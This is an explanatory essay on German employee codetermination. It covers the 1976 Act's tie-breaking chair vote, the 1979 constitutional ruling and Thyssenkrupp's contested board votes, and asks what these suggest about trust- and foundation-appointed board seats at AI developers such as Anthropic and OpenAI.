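# German employee codetermination and the chair's casting vote as a model for AI company boards

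## Company boards and the seats that owners do not fill

Codetermination is the legal right of employees to elect some of a company's board members. In large German companies, employees and their unions fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. The shareholder side can choose the chair without the employees' support, and the chair has a second vote when a ballot is tied, so shareholders can still prevail if the board splits evenly between the two sides.

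Two American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also let people other than investors choose directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints all of it. Both companies cite a public mission as the reason, whereas German law is meant to give employees a voice. The AI arrangements are only a few years old, but the German rule dates from 1976, so its record may offer hints about how such seats affect a company.

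### What a board decides

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has the board either manage a company's business itself or direct the people who do. In practice, the board picks the chief executive, who hires everyone else, and monitors the chief executive's performance. Directors normally decide by majority vote. Most business decisions do not need the shareholders' consent, but some major transactions do, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for companies.

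Shareholders normally elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, so whoever holds more than half the votes can ordinarily fill every seat. The same majority can usually remove directors too. Delaware law requires no reason for removal unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case shareholders generally need cause. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it also pointed out that only stockholders can sue directors for failing in their duties, and concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability in company law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

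This is why the power to choose directors amounts to control of the company. A shareholder with 51 percent of the votes cannot cancel a product herself, but she can elect directors who will appoint a chief executive to cancel it, and she can replace the directors if they refuse. Her control is limited because directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, not just to whoever elected them. A chief executive with a loyal staff may also be hard to dismiss, even when the law allows it.

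### One board or two

An American company has a single board, and executives may sit on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the US public.

Neither could hold both positions in a German stock corporation, which has separate management and supervisory boards. Daimler Truck, a German truck maker, explains on its website that the management board runs the business independently, the supervisory board appoints, dismisses and supervises the managers, and nobody may belong to both. The supervisory board may not take over the running of the company, but certain kinds of transaction need its consent. If it refuses, the management board can ask the shareholders' meeting to override the refusal, which requires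 three quarters of the votes cast. The supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years at a time and can dismiss them early only for a serious reason, such as gross neglect of their duties or a shareholder vote of no confidence.

A German employee representative votes on who the executives are and on the transactions reserved for the supervisory board, but not on the ordinary running of the business. A director of an American company has broader formal power and can vote on anything the board takes up. But the American director may serve alongside the executives the board is supposed to oversee, and may depend on them for much of the board's information.

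### Profits, shareholder votes and board votes

Owning part of a company usually brings a claim on its profits and a vote in shareholder elections, which gives the owner some influence over who gets a vote on the board. The law allows a company to separate these, though people tend to think of them as a single thing, ownership.

Marlow Instruments makes laboratory scales. It has 40 employees, five directors and 100 shares, of which Ines holds 60, Jonas 30 and Petra 10. Each share earns one percent of the profits and carries one vote. Ines therefore receives 60 percent of the profits and picks all five directors. The directors decide what the company does by voting on the board, where Ines has no vote unless she makes herself a director.

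A company can separate profits from shareholder votes by selling shares that carry no votes. Suppose Marlow needs money and sells 100 new shares of this kind to an investor called Tomas. Tomas now has a claim on half the profits but no say in who runs the company. Ines now gets 30 percent of the profits instead of 60, but she still has 60 percent of the votes.

With the original 100 shares, Ines could instead give her fortune away and keep control. Marlow would issue her one special share that earns nothing but always carries 51 percent of the votes, and she would donate her other 60 shares to a hospital. She would then have no claim on the profits but would still pick all five directors.

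The last separation matters most for codetermination. Ines is back to her 60 ordinary shares, but Marlow's employees now elect two of the five directors, although they have no claim on profits and no vote at the shareholders' meeting. Ines's three directors can still outvote them by voting together. If the employees elect three directors instead, Ines loses control of the board but keeps her other rights as majority shareholder.

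If Marlow instead has six directors, three from each side, a motion that divides the sides ties and fails, so neither side can act without the other. But if Ines's directors choose the chair, and the chair has a second vote to break ties, Ines again wins every vote that divides the sides. Parity, an equal number of seats for each side, therefore does not by itself give them equal power.

American companies often separate profits from shareholder votes, usually so that founders can keep most of the votes after selling most of the company. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, as did 41 percent of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. These figures come from the finance professor Jay Ritter and are cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas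 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic makes all of Marlow's separations. One class of its shares receives profits but has no general votes, another has 50.1 percent of the general votes but receives no profits, and a third elects most of the board and also receives no profits.

Germany and Delaware reach the last separation by different legal routes. German law lets employees elect directors without owning shares. In Delaware, a company's charter, the certificate of incorporation that sets out its share classes, can give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors. A company that wants outsiders to choose directors can therefore issue them a special share. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can remove, without cause, the directors they elected. If Marlow were a Delaware company and its employees held such a share, Ines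 could not vote their two directors out simply because she disliked them. The charter can also give one director more votes than another, so a Delaware company could give its chair a tie-breaking vote too.

### Who fills a non-owner seat

A non-owner seat is a board seat whose director is chosen by people acting in some role other than investor. The definition depends on their role because they may technically hold a share, as the Delaware route shows. It excludes most independent directors, who have no job at the company or business ties to it but are usually elected by shareholders.

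Employee-elected seats are the oldest kind discussed here, and many European countries require them. According to worker-participation.eu's *Board-level employee representation*, a comparison of national rules, employees have a single seat in Croatia and on smaller French boards, and half the seats in German companies with 2,000 or more employees. The requirement starts at 25 employees in Sweden and at 1,000 in Luxembourg. Employees hold one third of the supervisory board seats in German corporations with more than 500 and up to 2,000 employees, according to *Employees Have a Say* (2026), an explainer from the metalworkers' union IG Metall.

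Anthropic has trustee-chosen seats. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also held 26 percent of the company's equity when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. But its sole power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, not from the size of that stake, under the terms the company agreed to in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

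Those who fill these seats have different things to lose. Employees could lose their wages and workplace, so it is fairly easy to guess what their representatives will defend. A trustee with no money at stake is much harder to predict, and a foundation has both a mission and a fortune tied to the company's success. A finding about one kind of seat may therefore not apply to another, even where the votes are divided the same way.

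### Works councils are a separate institution

German employees are also represented in the workplace by works councils, which accounts of codetermination often discuss together with board seats. A works council represents everyone employed at a site. *Co-determination at workplace level in Germany* (2024), a guide from the DGB, the country's trade union confederation, lists what the council can negotiate with the employer: working hours, shift schedules and overtime, bonuses, training, health and safety, data protection and the design of work. The employer must consult the council before every dismissal. A trade union, by contrast, covers one or more whole industries and bargains over matters such as pay scales and weekly hours.

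The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, allows employees to elect a works council at any site with five or more permanent staff. They vote by secret ballot, normally every four years, and the law requires the council and employer to cooperate "in a spirit of mutual trust". Staff have to start the process themselves, and at many sites nobody does. *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (2025), an article in the German labour research newsletter Böckler Impuls, reports that about 37 percent of employees in private establishments with at least five staff had a works council in 2024, down 13 percentage points from 1996.

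Employee representatives on the supervisory board vote on who becomes chief executive but do not negotiate shifts there, since contesting a shift plan is a matter for the works council, which has no vote on the chief executive. The DGB notes that large industrial sites almost always have a works council, so companies whose employees hold half the board seats will mostly have both institutions. Some of what looks like the effect of board seats may therefore come from works council bargaining, and a company that copied only the seats would be copying only part of the arrangement.

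### What a public benefit corporation permits

The law limits what directors may pursue, whoever chooses them. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider employees or the public only as a means to that end. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter.

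Directors must balance the interests of stockholders and the public, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. Under the Delaware Code, a director meets this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Directors therefore have wide protection whether they delay a profitable product for the public's sake or weigh the same interests and release it. Only stockholders can sue, not the members of the public whom the company's purpose is meant to benefit. Those stockholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must also report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years.

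A court first applied these rules to a sale of control in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was running short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that raised their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that MPower's directors had to seek the best price reasonably available, as directors who sell control of an ordinary company must. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to apply that standard and dismissed the claim, as the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. The stockholders had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested, and they challenged only the search for a better price, not how the directors had weighed the public purpose. The directors therefore did not have to defend the deal as good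 for the public.

Anthropic made much the same point in 2023, when it explained why it also wanted a trust. It said the corporate form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. A charter can be stricter than the statute, and OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Otherwise, the form gives directors wide discretion. The power to choose them therefore matters more, because boards with different sympathies could lawfully take the same company in different directions.

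### The question for AI companies

Shareholders of large German companies gave up half the seats on their supervisory boards but kept control. Should we expect AI companies with non-owner seats to also behave much as they would if investors had chosen every director?

Marlow's owner kept control of a board split equally between owners and employees because her side supplied the chair, who had the casting vote. A casting vote doesn't help investors in an AI company if a trust elects most of the directors or a foundation appoints all of them. But a majority of seats changes a company's conduct only if the directors who hold them are willing to vote against its financial interests. German employees have a clearer motive to do that than trustees or a foundation, because they have jobs to protect.

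German shareholders cannot vote codetermination away, although IG Metall complains that some companies avoid it by adopting European or foreign legal forms. By contrast, the AI companies' non-owner seats depend on charters and agreements that the companies helped write and that the parties can rewrite under certain conditions.

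## The German Act of 1976: equal seats and a second vote for the chair

In January 1973 West Germany's chancellor, Willy Brandt, promised to extend codetermination on the "principle of equal rights and balance between employees and shareholders". Unions had been campaigning for such a law since 1962 against employers' resistance, according to Lauschke's history of the Act, *Mehr Demokratie in der Wirtschaft*. The government's bill reached the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in February 1974. It was revised several times before it passed on 18 March 1976 (German History in Documents and Images, *Equality between Capital and the Work Force through Co-determination*, 1973). The Free Democrats, the smaller governing party, later said that their constitutional objections had changed the bill on decisive points.

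### Which companies and which seats

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) applies to companies that usually have more than 2,000 employees and are stock corporations, limited liability companies or one of a few other legal forms. A parent company must count the employees of the companies it controls, so a holding company with a small head office can still fall under the Act. Coal and steel companies have their own law from 1951, smaller companies follow a rule that gives employees one third of the supervisory board seats, and companies with mainly charitable or scientific aims are exempt.

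Only employees in Germany count towards the threshold, according to *Codetermination in Germany* (Fulton, 2020), a guide for the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung. At the end of 2016, employees held half the seats in 641 companies of this size, including 354 limited liability companies and 234 stock corporations.

The size of the board depends on the number of employees, though a smaller company may choose a larger board in its articles of association.

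| Employees | Shareholder seats | Seats for the company's own employees | Union seats | Board size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| More than 20,000 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

One of the seats for the company's own employees must go to an executive employee, a senior manager below the management board. The executive employees nominate two candidates in a secret ballot. Unions nominate candidates for the union seats, usually their own full-time officials. The whole workforce then votes on all the employee-side seats, directly or, in most companies with more than 8,000 employees, through elected delegates. Fulton notes that the ordinary employees who win seats are normally leading members of the works council.

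The employee side of a 20-seat board has six ordinary employees, three union representatives and one senior manager. They won't always want the same thing. The senior manager works for the executives whom the board supervises, and a union official may care about the whole industry while a works council chair cares about one factory.

### Electing the chair

Suppose Marlow Instruments, the maker of laboratory scales, is now a German stock corporation with 25,000 employees in Germany. Ines still has 60 percent of the votes at the shareholders' meeting, so she can choose all ten shareholder members of the company's supervisory board.

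The board elects a chair and a vice-chair from among its members. Under section 27 of the Act, each needs votes from two thirds of the members the board is required to have, which is 14 votes on a board of 20. Even if Ines's ten members all back the same candidate, they need four votes from the employee side, and the employee side would likewise need four of hers.

If the board fails to elect either officer this way, the two sides vote separately. The shareholder members elect the chair and the employee members elect the vice-chair, each by a majority of the votes cast. Ines's members can therefore reject every compromise candidate and then elect the person they wanted. The employee members have little to gain from opposing her candidate in the joint vote, because the most they can secure is the vice-chair, who has no casting vote even when the chair is away.

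### Breaking a tie

Marlow's management board now wants to close a factory, and the company's rules require the supervisory board's consent. An ordinary decision needs a majority of the votes cast. All ten shareholder members vote for the closure and all ten employee members vote against it, so the motion has no majority.

Under Section 29, the board then holds a second ballot on the same question. The chair gets a second vote only if that ballot is also tied, so the chair cannot use it to turn a narrow defeat into a tie. Ines's chair uses the second vote, and the closure passes by 11 votes to 10.

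The result can change if members don't vote with their own side. Suppose each side has n seats and everyone votes, but k shareholder members vote for the employees' position and j employee members vote for the shareholders' position. The shareholders' position then gets n − k + j votes and the employees' position gets n − j + k. Whatever the size of the board, the shareholders' position wins outright if j is greater than k, and wins by the chair's second vote if j equals k.

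This assumes the chair stays with the shareholder side. If the chair is one of the k defectors, the second vote helps the employees, and the shareholder side wins only when j is greater than k.

If one of Ines's members misses the meeting, the closure loses by 9 votes to 10, and the chair gets no second vote because the vote isn't tied. An abstention has the same effect because only votes cast count. A defection changes the margin by two votes instead of one, since it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If s shareholder members and e employee members cast no vote, the shareholder side wins when 2j + e is at least 2k + s.

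| Vote on closing the factory | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are united | 10 | 10 | Chair decides |
| One shareholder member defects | 9 | 11 | Closure fails |
| One shareholder member defects and one employee member crosses over | 10 | 10 | Chair decides |
| One shareholder member is absent | 9 | 10 | Closure fails |
| Two shareholder members are absent and one employee member crosses over | 9 | 9 | Chair decides |

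The shareholder side can guard against a planned absence because German company law lets an absent member send a written vote through another member. The Act extends this to the chair's second vote. A written vote does not help when a colleague abstains on purpose. Neither side can block a decision by walking out, because half of the members are enough for a quorum.

The casting vote therefore protects shareholders only when their board members vote together. Nine of the ten shareholder members can want the closure and still lose if the tenth votes with the employees. Ines is fairly safe because she chose all ten. If she had to share the seats with another large investor who disagreed with her about the factory, the second vote might not help her.

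### Appointing executives

Section 31 makes the board try harder to agree on who runs the company. A candidate for the management board first needs the votes of two thirds of the members, or 14 on a board of 20. If nobody gets them, a mediation committee has a month to propose someone. The committee has four members: the chair, the vice-chair and one member elected by each side. When the board votes again, it may also consider other candidates, and this time 11 votes are enough. If that vote fails too, the board votes once more, and the chair has two votes.

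A united shareholder side can therefore appoint Marlow's chief executive with its ten ordinary votes and the chair's extra one. The employee members can delay the appointment and make their opposition clear, but they cannot prevent it. The same steps apply to dismissing an executive.

The required majority here is a share of all the members, not of the votes cast, so an absence doesn't lower the number of votes needed. If one of Ines's members is missing and nobody changes sides, her side has only ten votes even with the chair's second vote, and her candidate fails. The employee side's ten votes aren't enough either, so the post stays empty. A defection is more serious, because the ten employee members and one shareholder member would have 11 votes and could appoint a chief executive whom the other nine shareholder members oppose.

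The Act also requires a labour director on the management board, with the same standing as the other executives. Employees have no veto over this appointment. The shareholder side can fill the post even if most employee members vote against it, as the constitutional court confirmed in 1979.

### What the board cannot decide

Winning a vote on the supervisory board gives either side only limited power, because the management board runs the business. According to Fulton, companies are likely to require the supervisory board's consent for major investments, large loans, factory closures, and moves into or out of a line of business. If the employee members and one defector block the closure of Marlow's factory, they keep it open for now, but they can't order the executives to build a new production line there.

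With a three-quarters vote, the shareholders can override even a refusal. If everyone votes, Ines can't reach that with her own 60 percent or by adding Petra's 10 percent, but she can with Jonas's 30 percent. An owner who loses a vote because of a defector therefore has a remedy, but it takes more than the simple majority that let her fill the seats.

The shareholders' meeting also keeps its power over fundamental decisions about the company, and employees have no vote there. If Marlow owns at least a quarter of another company that the Act also covers, Marlow's executives must follow the supervisory board's instructions when they vote those shares on certain matters, such as choosing the other company's board members or dissolving it. Under section 32, the shareholder members alone can decide these instructions, so Marlow's employees cannot use their board seats to influence who fills the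 shareholder seats at the other company.

### Members' duties

Every member of the supervisory board has the same legal duties, whoever chose them. Fulton explains that employee representatives must act in the best interests of the company, receive the same pay as the other members and may be personally liable for damage they cause through carelessness. Companies normally insure them against this liability. Unions encourage, and sometimes require, their representatives to donate most of their board pay to union-linked bodies.

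An employee member who votes to keep the factory open must therefore be able to defend that vote as good for Marlow, not only for the factory's workers. A works council chair may honestly believe that the company will need the workers' skills in five years, while Ines's members may honestly believe that it won't survive that long unless it cuts costs now. Both can vote with their own side without breaching their duty.

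The Act also gives employee members some independence. The company may not obstruct their work on the board or hold back their careers because of it, and voters can't easily remove a member for siding with the shareholders. To remove an ordinary employee from the board early, three quarters of the ordinary employees must request a vote, and three quarters of the votes cast must then favour removal. A union can request a vote on its own representative without the employees' support, but removal still requires three quarters of the votes cast.

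### The constitutional ruling of 1979

Employers and shareholders challenged the Act before the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1979), Germany's constitutional court. They argued that it violated the constitutional protection of property, among other rights, because it gave employees parity in practice, and sometimes more than parity. The court rejected the challenge on 1 March 1979.

Much of the court's reasoning depended on its definition of parity, under which neither side can force a decision through without at least some support from the other. The Act falls short of parity by that definition because the chair's second vote gives shareholders what the court called a slight preponderance.

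The employers gave several arguments that this advantage was not real. They said shareholder members might be absent, but the court replied that absence was not the normal case and that written votes could largely make up for it. The employers also predicted that employees would vote as a bloc while shareholders would split. The court expected the opposite, if anything, because the employee side had to include ordinary employees, senior managers and union representatives, whereas a majority of shareholders could fill all the seats on their side and leave minority shareholders with none.

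The employers also argued that the second vote was practically worthless because the law pushed the sides to agree, and a chair who overruled the employees would risk a confrontation. The Bundesverfassungsgericht answered that this risk exists in any form of codetermination in which owners outvote employees, however large the owners' margin. The law still gives shareholders the advantage, even if they choose not to use it. The court added that employees depend on agreement more than shareholders do, because without it they will lose the vote.

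This is a good answer to the legal question of what powers the Act confers, but it doesn't show how often shareholders will be willing to use them. The court acknowledged that much would depend on whether the sides were prepared to cooperate, which no law could guarantee.

The court then had to decide whether the remaining loss of control went too far. It reasoned that a shareholder's influence over a company is already indirect, because she acts through meetings and boards that decide by majority, and other shareholders can outvote her. In the court's view, it made no difference in principle if the winning majority on a supervisory board included members the owners did not choose, provided that some shareholder representatives voted with them. The court pointed out that this could also happen on a board where employees had only a third of the seats.

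It concluded that a codetermination law is within constitutional limits at least when it meets three conditions. No one may be able to decide on the capital invested in the company against the will of all the shareholders. Codetermination must not take away shareholders' control over the choice of the company's leadership, and shareholders must keep the final say. The casting vote allowed the Act to meet these conditions even though employees held half the seats. The first condition rules out only decisions that all the shareholders oppose, so the Act can allow a decision that most shareholder members oppose, if enough of the others vote with the employees.

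The Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled only on the provisions before it. It did not decide whether a law giving employees full parity would be constitutional, and it expressly declined to say how far parliament could go. The court accepted that the Act's effects were uncertain, but it found parliament's forecast that companies would continue to function reasonable, partly because coal and steel companies had coped with full parity for more than 20 years. If the forecast proved wrong, parliament would have a duty to correct the law.

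### How employers and unions read the rule

Employers and unions both found something to welcome in the court's ruling. Kittner (1979) collected their reactions in *Zur verfassungsrechtlichen Zukunft von Reformpolitik, Mitbestimmung und Gewerkschaftsfreiheit*. The employers' federation acknowledged that the court had ruled only on the 1976 Act, but argued that the court had recognised the owners' final say and control over choosing executives as constitutional standards for any codetermination law. Heinz Oskar Vetter, head of the trade union confederation DGB, refused to call the ruling a victory or a defeat and said the unions would not give up their goal of full parity.

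Kittner, IG Metall's legal counsel, thought the employers had misread the court. The court had said that a law is valid at least when owners keep the final say, and he seems to be right that this does not imply a law is invalid when they don't. He suspected that the judges had included the passage to reach a unanimous decision, and he conceded that it would give employers material for future arguments.

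He also questioned the court's concern that companies might become unable to make decisions. Businesses often set up joint ventures in which each partner owns half and both must agree, he noted, and nobody considers those unconstitutional. Joint ventures show that a company can operate without a tie-breaker, but their partners chose the arrangement and both have money at stake. A board divided between owners and employees might find it harder to agree.

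Kittner wrote that employers still had their final say, while unions had only a vague hope of getting more. IG Metall has kept to that view. Its *Laws on employee co-determination in German companies* (2018) describes the board as having parity but adds that shareholders always have one more vote in a tie. Fulton likewise writes that shareholder representatives can always outvote the employees, although employees can still influence the board by argument. "Always" is too strong, since the shareholder side can lose a vote if one of its members defects or is absent, but it is fair when they all attend and vote together.

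In court, employers had argued almost the reverse, that owners would rarely dare to use their extra vote. Some companies' behavior since then suggests that they find employee seats a burden even though shareholders can win the votes. Göres (2026), in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, reports that many companies get around the rules. Sick (2026), in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern*, an article from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, finds that a growing number avoid or ignore employee representation on the supervisory board, mainly by using the European company form. Sick also warns that a planned new legal form, the EU Inc., could make avoidance even easier. Companies may choose a European form for other reasons, such as doing business in several countries. But they would have little reason to work so hard to keep employees off the board if employee members made no difference whenever shareholders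 could outvote them.

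## Thyssenkrupp: the casting vote in use and the steel industry's neutral member

At Thyssenkrupp, a steel and engineering group with about 100,000 employees, the chair used the second vote twice within six months. Employees hold ten of the 20 seats on the group's supervisory board. The largest shareholder, the Krupp foundation, owns only 21 percent, so the other ten members had to vote together without a controlling owner to make them do so.

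### Two more executives, 2023

Miguel López became chief executive in June 2023 and began a programme to cut costs and raise margins. On 29 November the supervisory board voted on three new executives. The members unanimously chose Jens Schulte to replace the departing finance chief, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Employees criticize election of Thyssenkrupp board members*. The other two, Volkmar Dinstuhl and Ilse Henne, were to fill new posts that would enlarge the management board from three members to five. The shareholder side appointed them against the votes of every employee member.

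The employee members called this a "devastating signal" to staff at a time when the company was cutting or freezing investment. In a statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *thyssenkrupp under fire for expanding board amid cost cuts* (2023), they said the board had never before appointed executives over the employee side's objections. They also accused the shareholder members of losing interest in cooperation. The employee members had just helped elect Schulte, so they were evidently not trying to block everything López wanted.

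Thyssenkrupp said the new posts were meant to make each business answer to a particular executive (*Expansion and focus of the Executive Board on operational performance and portfolio*, 2023). The supervisory board's chair, Siegfried Russwurm, defended the decision to shareholders the following February. He said that five executives was a perfectly normal number for a group of this size, and that appeals to tradition left a bitter taste given where tradition had brought the company (*Bericht des Aufsichtsrats*, 2024).

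Thyssenkrupp's announcement did not mention a second vote, but Russwurm must have used it, because an executive needs at least 11 votes on a board of 20 and the shareholder side had ten members. In its annual report for the financial year that ended in September 2024, Thyssenkrupp disclosed that the chair had used the casting vote on two matters but did not name them. The mediation committee, which steps in when a candidate for the management board falls short of two thirds, met once that year.

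### A fifth of the steel business, 2024

The other matter was steel, Thyssenkrupp's original business and a recurring source of trouble. The shareholder side wanted the unit to stand on its own, and the company argued in its annual report that the rest of the group could not go on subsidising it. At the end of April 2024 the management board agreed in principle to sell 20 percent of the unit to EP Corporate Group, the energy company of the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský. Both companies hoped to move on to a 50-50 joint venture. Křetínský's company was supposed to help with the cost of electricity, a large expense for a steelmaker.

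Shop stewards warned that they might oppose the sale unless they received written assurances about jobs and sites. On 23 May the supervisory board approved it with the chair's second vote, against the votes of the employee members, and this time the company said so publicly (Thyssenkrupp, 2024). Tekin Nasikkol, who leads the steel business's works council and sits on the parent's supervisory board, said the vote had "buried the last hopes for a fair and democratic co-existence" between employers and employees, according to EUROMETAL's *Thyssenkrupp approves sale of tk Steel stake*.

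In each dispute, the employee side needed only one shareholder member to defect, and none did. Ursula Gather, who chairs the Krupp foundation, was one of the ten shareholder members, and the foundation had publicly welcomed the larger management board.

### What the votes achieved

The appointments took effect in January 2024. Henne, whom every employee member had opposed, now chairs the supervisory board of the steel subsidiary, where employees have stronger rights than at the parent.

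The partnership that Russwurm's second vote secured lasted about 15 months. Křetínský's EP Corporate Group acquired its 20 percent stake in July 2024 and negotiated for another 30 percent without reaching an agreement. In September 2025 the Indian company Jindal Steel International made a non-binding offer for the steel business. EP withdrew the next month, saying that it respected Thyssenkrupp's preference for talks with Jindal, according to AIST's *thyssenkrupp Steel Stakeholder Ends Joint Venture Talks* (2025). Thyssenkrupp took the stake back for the price it had received, Kienle reported.

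In May 2026 Thyssenkrupp (2026) announced that it and Jindal had agreed to pause their talks too, though it still wanted an autonomous steel business. By then it had agreed with IG Metall on a restructuring of the unit (S&P Global, *Thyssenkrupp and Jindal Steel pause talks regarding potential sale of stake*).

In October 2026 Gather told a newspaper that the time was right to make the steel unit an independent company. The parent plans to keep half of it, according to Haas (2026), in *Thyssenkrupp’s largest shareholder nods to Steel spin-off*. A few days later López said the group would next prepare its steel business for a spin-off. He conceded that the attempts to work with partners had failed and ruled out a sale for now, according to trend's *Thyssenkrupp plant Börsengang der Stahl-Sparte* (2026).

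These events show the limits of winning a board vote. The chair's second vote let Thyssenkrupp sell a fifth of the steel business, but it could not make the buyer take the next 30 percent, and the group still had to negotiate with the union to restructure the plants. The events do not vindicate the employee members, who had wanted guarantees and had not, as far as is known, predicted that Křetínský would leave.

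### How often chairs use the second vote

According to Thyssenkrupp's annual report, all the members on both sides agreed that the casting vote should remain "an absolute exception". The shareholder side had already won with it twice, which made this easier for that side to agree to. Still, the employee side's complaint in 2023 suggests that such votes had been rare at Thyssenkrupp, at least over the choice of executives.

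Companies may choose not to disclose when a chair uses the second vote, so it is harder to establish how often this happens across the several hundred German companies that have one. In June 2025 Thyssenkrupp's supervisory board extended López's contract by five years, to May 2031. Jürgen Kerner, the board's vice-chair and IG Metall's deputy leader, had said he would vote against the extension, citing "fundamental distrust". When Steitz and Käckenhoff asked whether Russwurm had needed the casting vote, the company declined to comment.

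Thyssenkrupp's *Report by the Supervisory Board* for that financial year records one meeting of the mediation committee, which suggests that somebody failed to get two thirds in the first vote. That may have been López, but the board also appointed a new finance chief and a new labour director that year. Even if it was López, one supporter on the employee side would have given him 11 votes and made the chair's second vote unnecessary. The report does not mention a casting vote, although the previous year's did.

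A count based on press reports would therefore probably miss some cases, particularly those about contracts and appointments rather than factories. It would also measure the chair's power poorly, since the second vote can affect a decision even when the chair doesn't use it.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the vote

Before Thyssenkrupp's board meets, the shareholder members and the employee members meet separately to discuss the agenda. There, each side can find out whether its members agree, and persuade or accommodate a likely defector. Much of the remaining work happens in committees, which met 31 times in the 2023/24 financial year, while the full board met six times. The executive committee, which prepares the board's meetings, held 12 of those committee meetings. Kerner, Nasikkol and Russwurm sit on it, according to Thyssenkrupp's list of members from June 2026.

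When members negotiate before the formal vote, they will often know what would happen if they failed to agree, and this influences the deal they make.

Marlow still wants to close its factory. Suppose the closure is worth €40 million to the shareholders, but forcing it through with the chair's second vote would cost them €15 million in strikes, resignations and lost goodwill. If talks with the employee side fail, the shareholders can still close the factory and gain €25 million. They will therefore agree to a package of severance pay, retraining and job guarantees only if it costs them less than €15 million. The employee side is better off with such a package than with losing the vote, so both sides have a reason to settle. If they do, all 20 members may vote for the closure, and the minutes will show no use of the chair's second vote.

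If the employees could veto the closure, failed talks would leave the shareholders with nothing, so they would be willing to spend almost the full €40 million on a package. With the casting vote, the employees can obtain at most what it would cost the shareholders to overrule them. If that cost exceeds €40 million, the shareholders cannot credibly threaten to overrule them, and the employees have a veto in practice. Employers made roughly this argument before the constitutional court in 1979.

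Real negotiators don't know each other's figures, which is one reason talks fail. Thyssenkrupp's shareholder members may have calculated in May 2024 that they would lose less from a confrontation than from the guarantees the shop stewards wanted. Or each side may have expected the other to give way. In either case, a tied vote means that bargaining failed. A unanimous vote is more ambiguous, because the employee members may have won a generous package or seen no point in losing publicly.

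### The coal and steel Act of 1951

In the coal and steel industries, a neutral board member breaks ties. The arrangement dates from 1947, when the British occupation authorities introduced equal representation in Ruhr industries over employers' opposition. After the Federal Republic was founded in 1949, employers wanted to abolish the model and unions wanted to extend it to every industry. The unions threatened a major strike, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer brokered a compromise that kept the model in coal and steel but did not extend it to other industries, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Co-Determination Law* (1951).

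The law is still in force, and the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection publishes its current wording as the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951). It applies to stock corporations and limited liability companies that mainly mine coal or iron ore or produce iron and steel, and that usually have more than 1,000 employees. A company stops being covered only after it has failed to meet one of these conditions for six financial years in a row. Fulton estimates that the Act covers about 30 companies.

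The usual board has 11 members. Each side has four representatives and one additional member, and the eleventh member is neutral. Companies with more capital can have similarly composed boards of 15 or 21.

On the employee side of an 11-member board, the works councils nominate two of the company's employees, and union confederations propose two more members and the side's "additional member". Shareholders formally elect all five but must accept the works councils' nominations. Unlike the Act of 1976, the steel industry's law reserves no seat for a senior manager, so the employee side has one fewer obvious source of division.

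The neutral member and the two additional members must not work for the company or have a significant economic interest in it. They also must not represent a union or employers' association, or have done so in the year before the election.

The board and the shareholders choose the neutral member in several steps:

1. The other ten members make a nomination. It needs a majority of all ten, including at least three members from each side. Five shareholder members and one employee member would be a majority, but they could not nominate anyone.
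2. The shareholders' meeting votes on the nominee.
3. If the board cannot agree or the shareholders turn the nominee down, each side elects two members of a conciliation committee, which has a month to put forward three candidates. The shareholders must choose one of them unless they have an important reason to refuse all three.
4. If they refuse, the committee can ask a regional appeal court to review their reasons. If the court rejects those reasons, the shareholders must elect one of the three. If it accepts them, the committee puts forward three more names.
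5. If the court also upholds a second refusal, or if the committee submits no names, the shareholders choose the neutral member themselves.

The last step gives shareholders an advantage, despite the term "neutral member". If the employee side rejects every candidate, the shareholders may end up choosing the member alone. The shareholders' two committee members might even try to bring this about by refusing to agree on any names. They can't do so by staying away without a good excuse, because the committee may proceed with two members present. But the Act does not specify what happens if all four attend and split evenly over the candidates. Even when the shareholders choose alone, they must pick an outsider with no significant stake in the company.

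The neutral member is hard to remove, because at least three board members must apply to a court, which can dismiss the person only for good cause. A neutral member who angers one side in a close vote therefore keeps the seat for the rest of the term, though that side may refuse to support a renewal.

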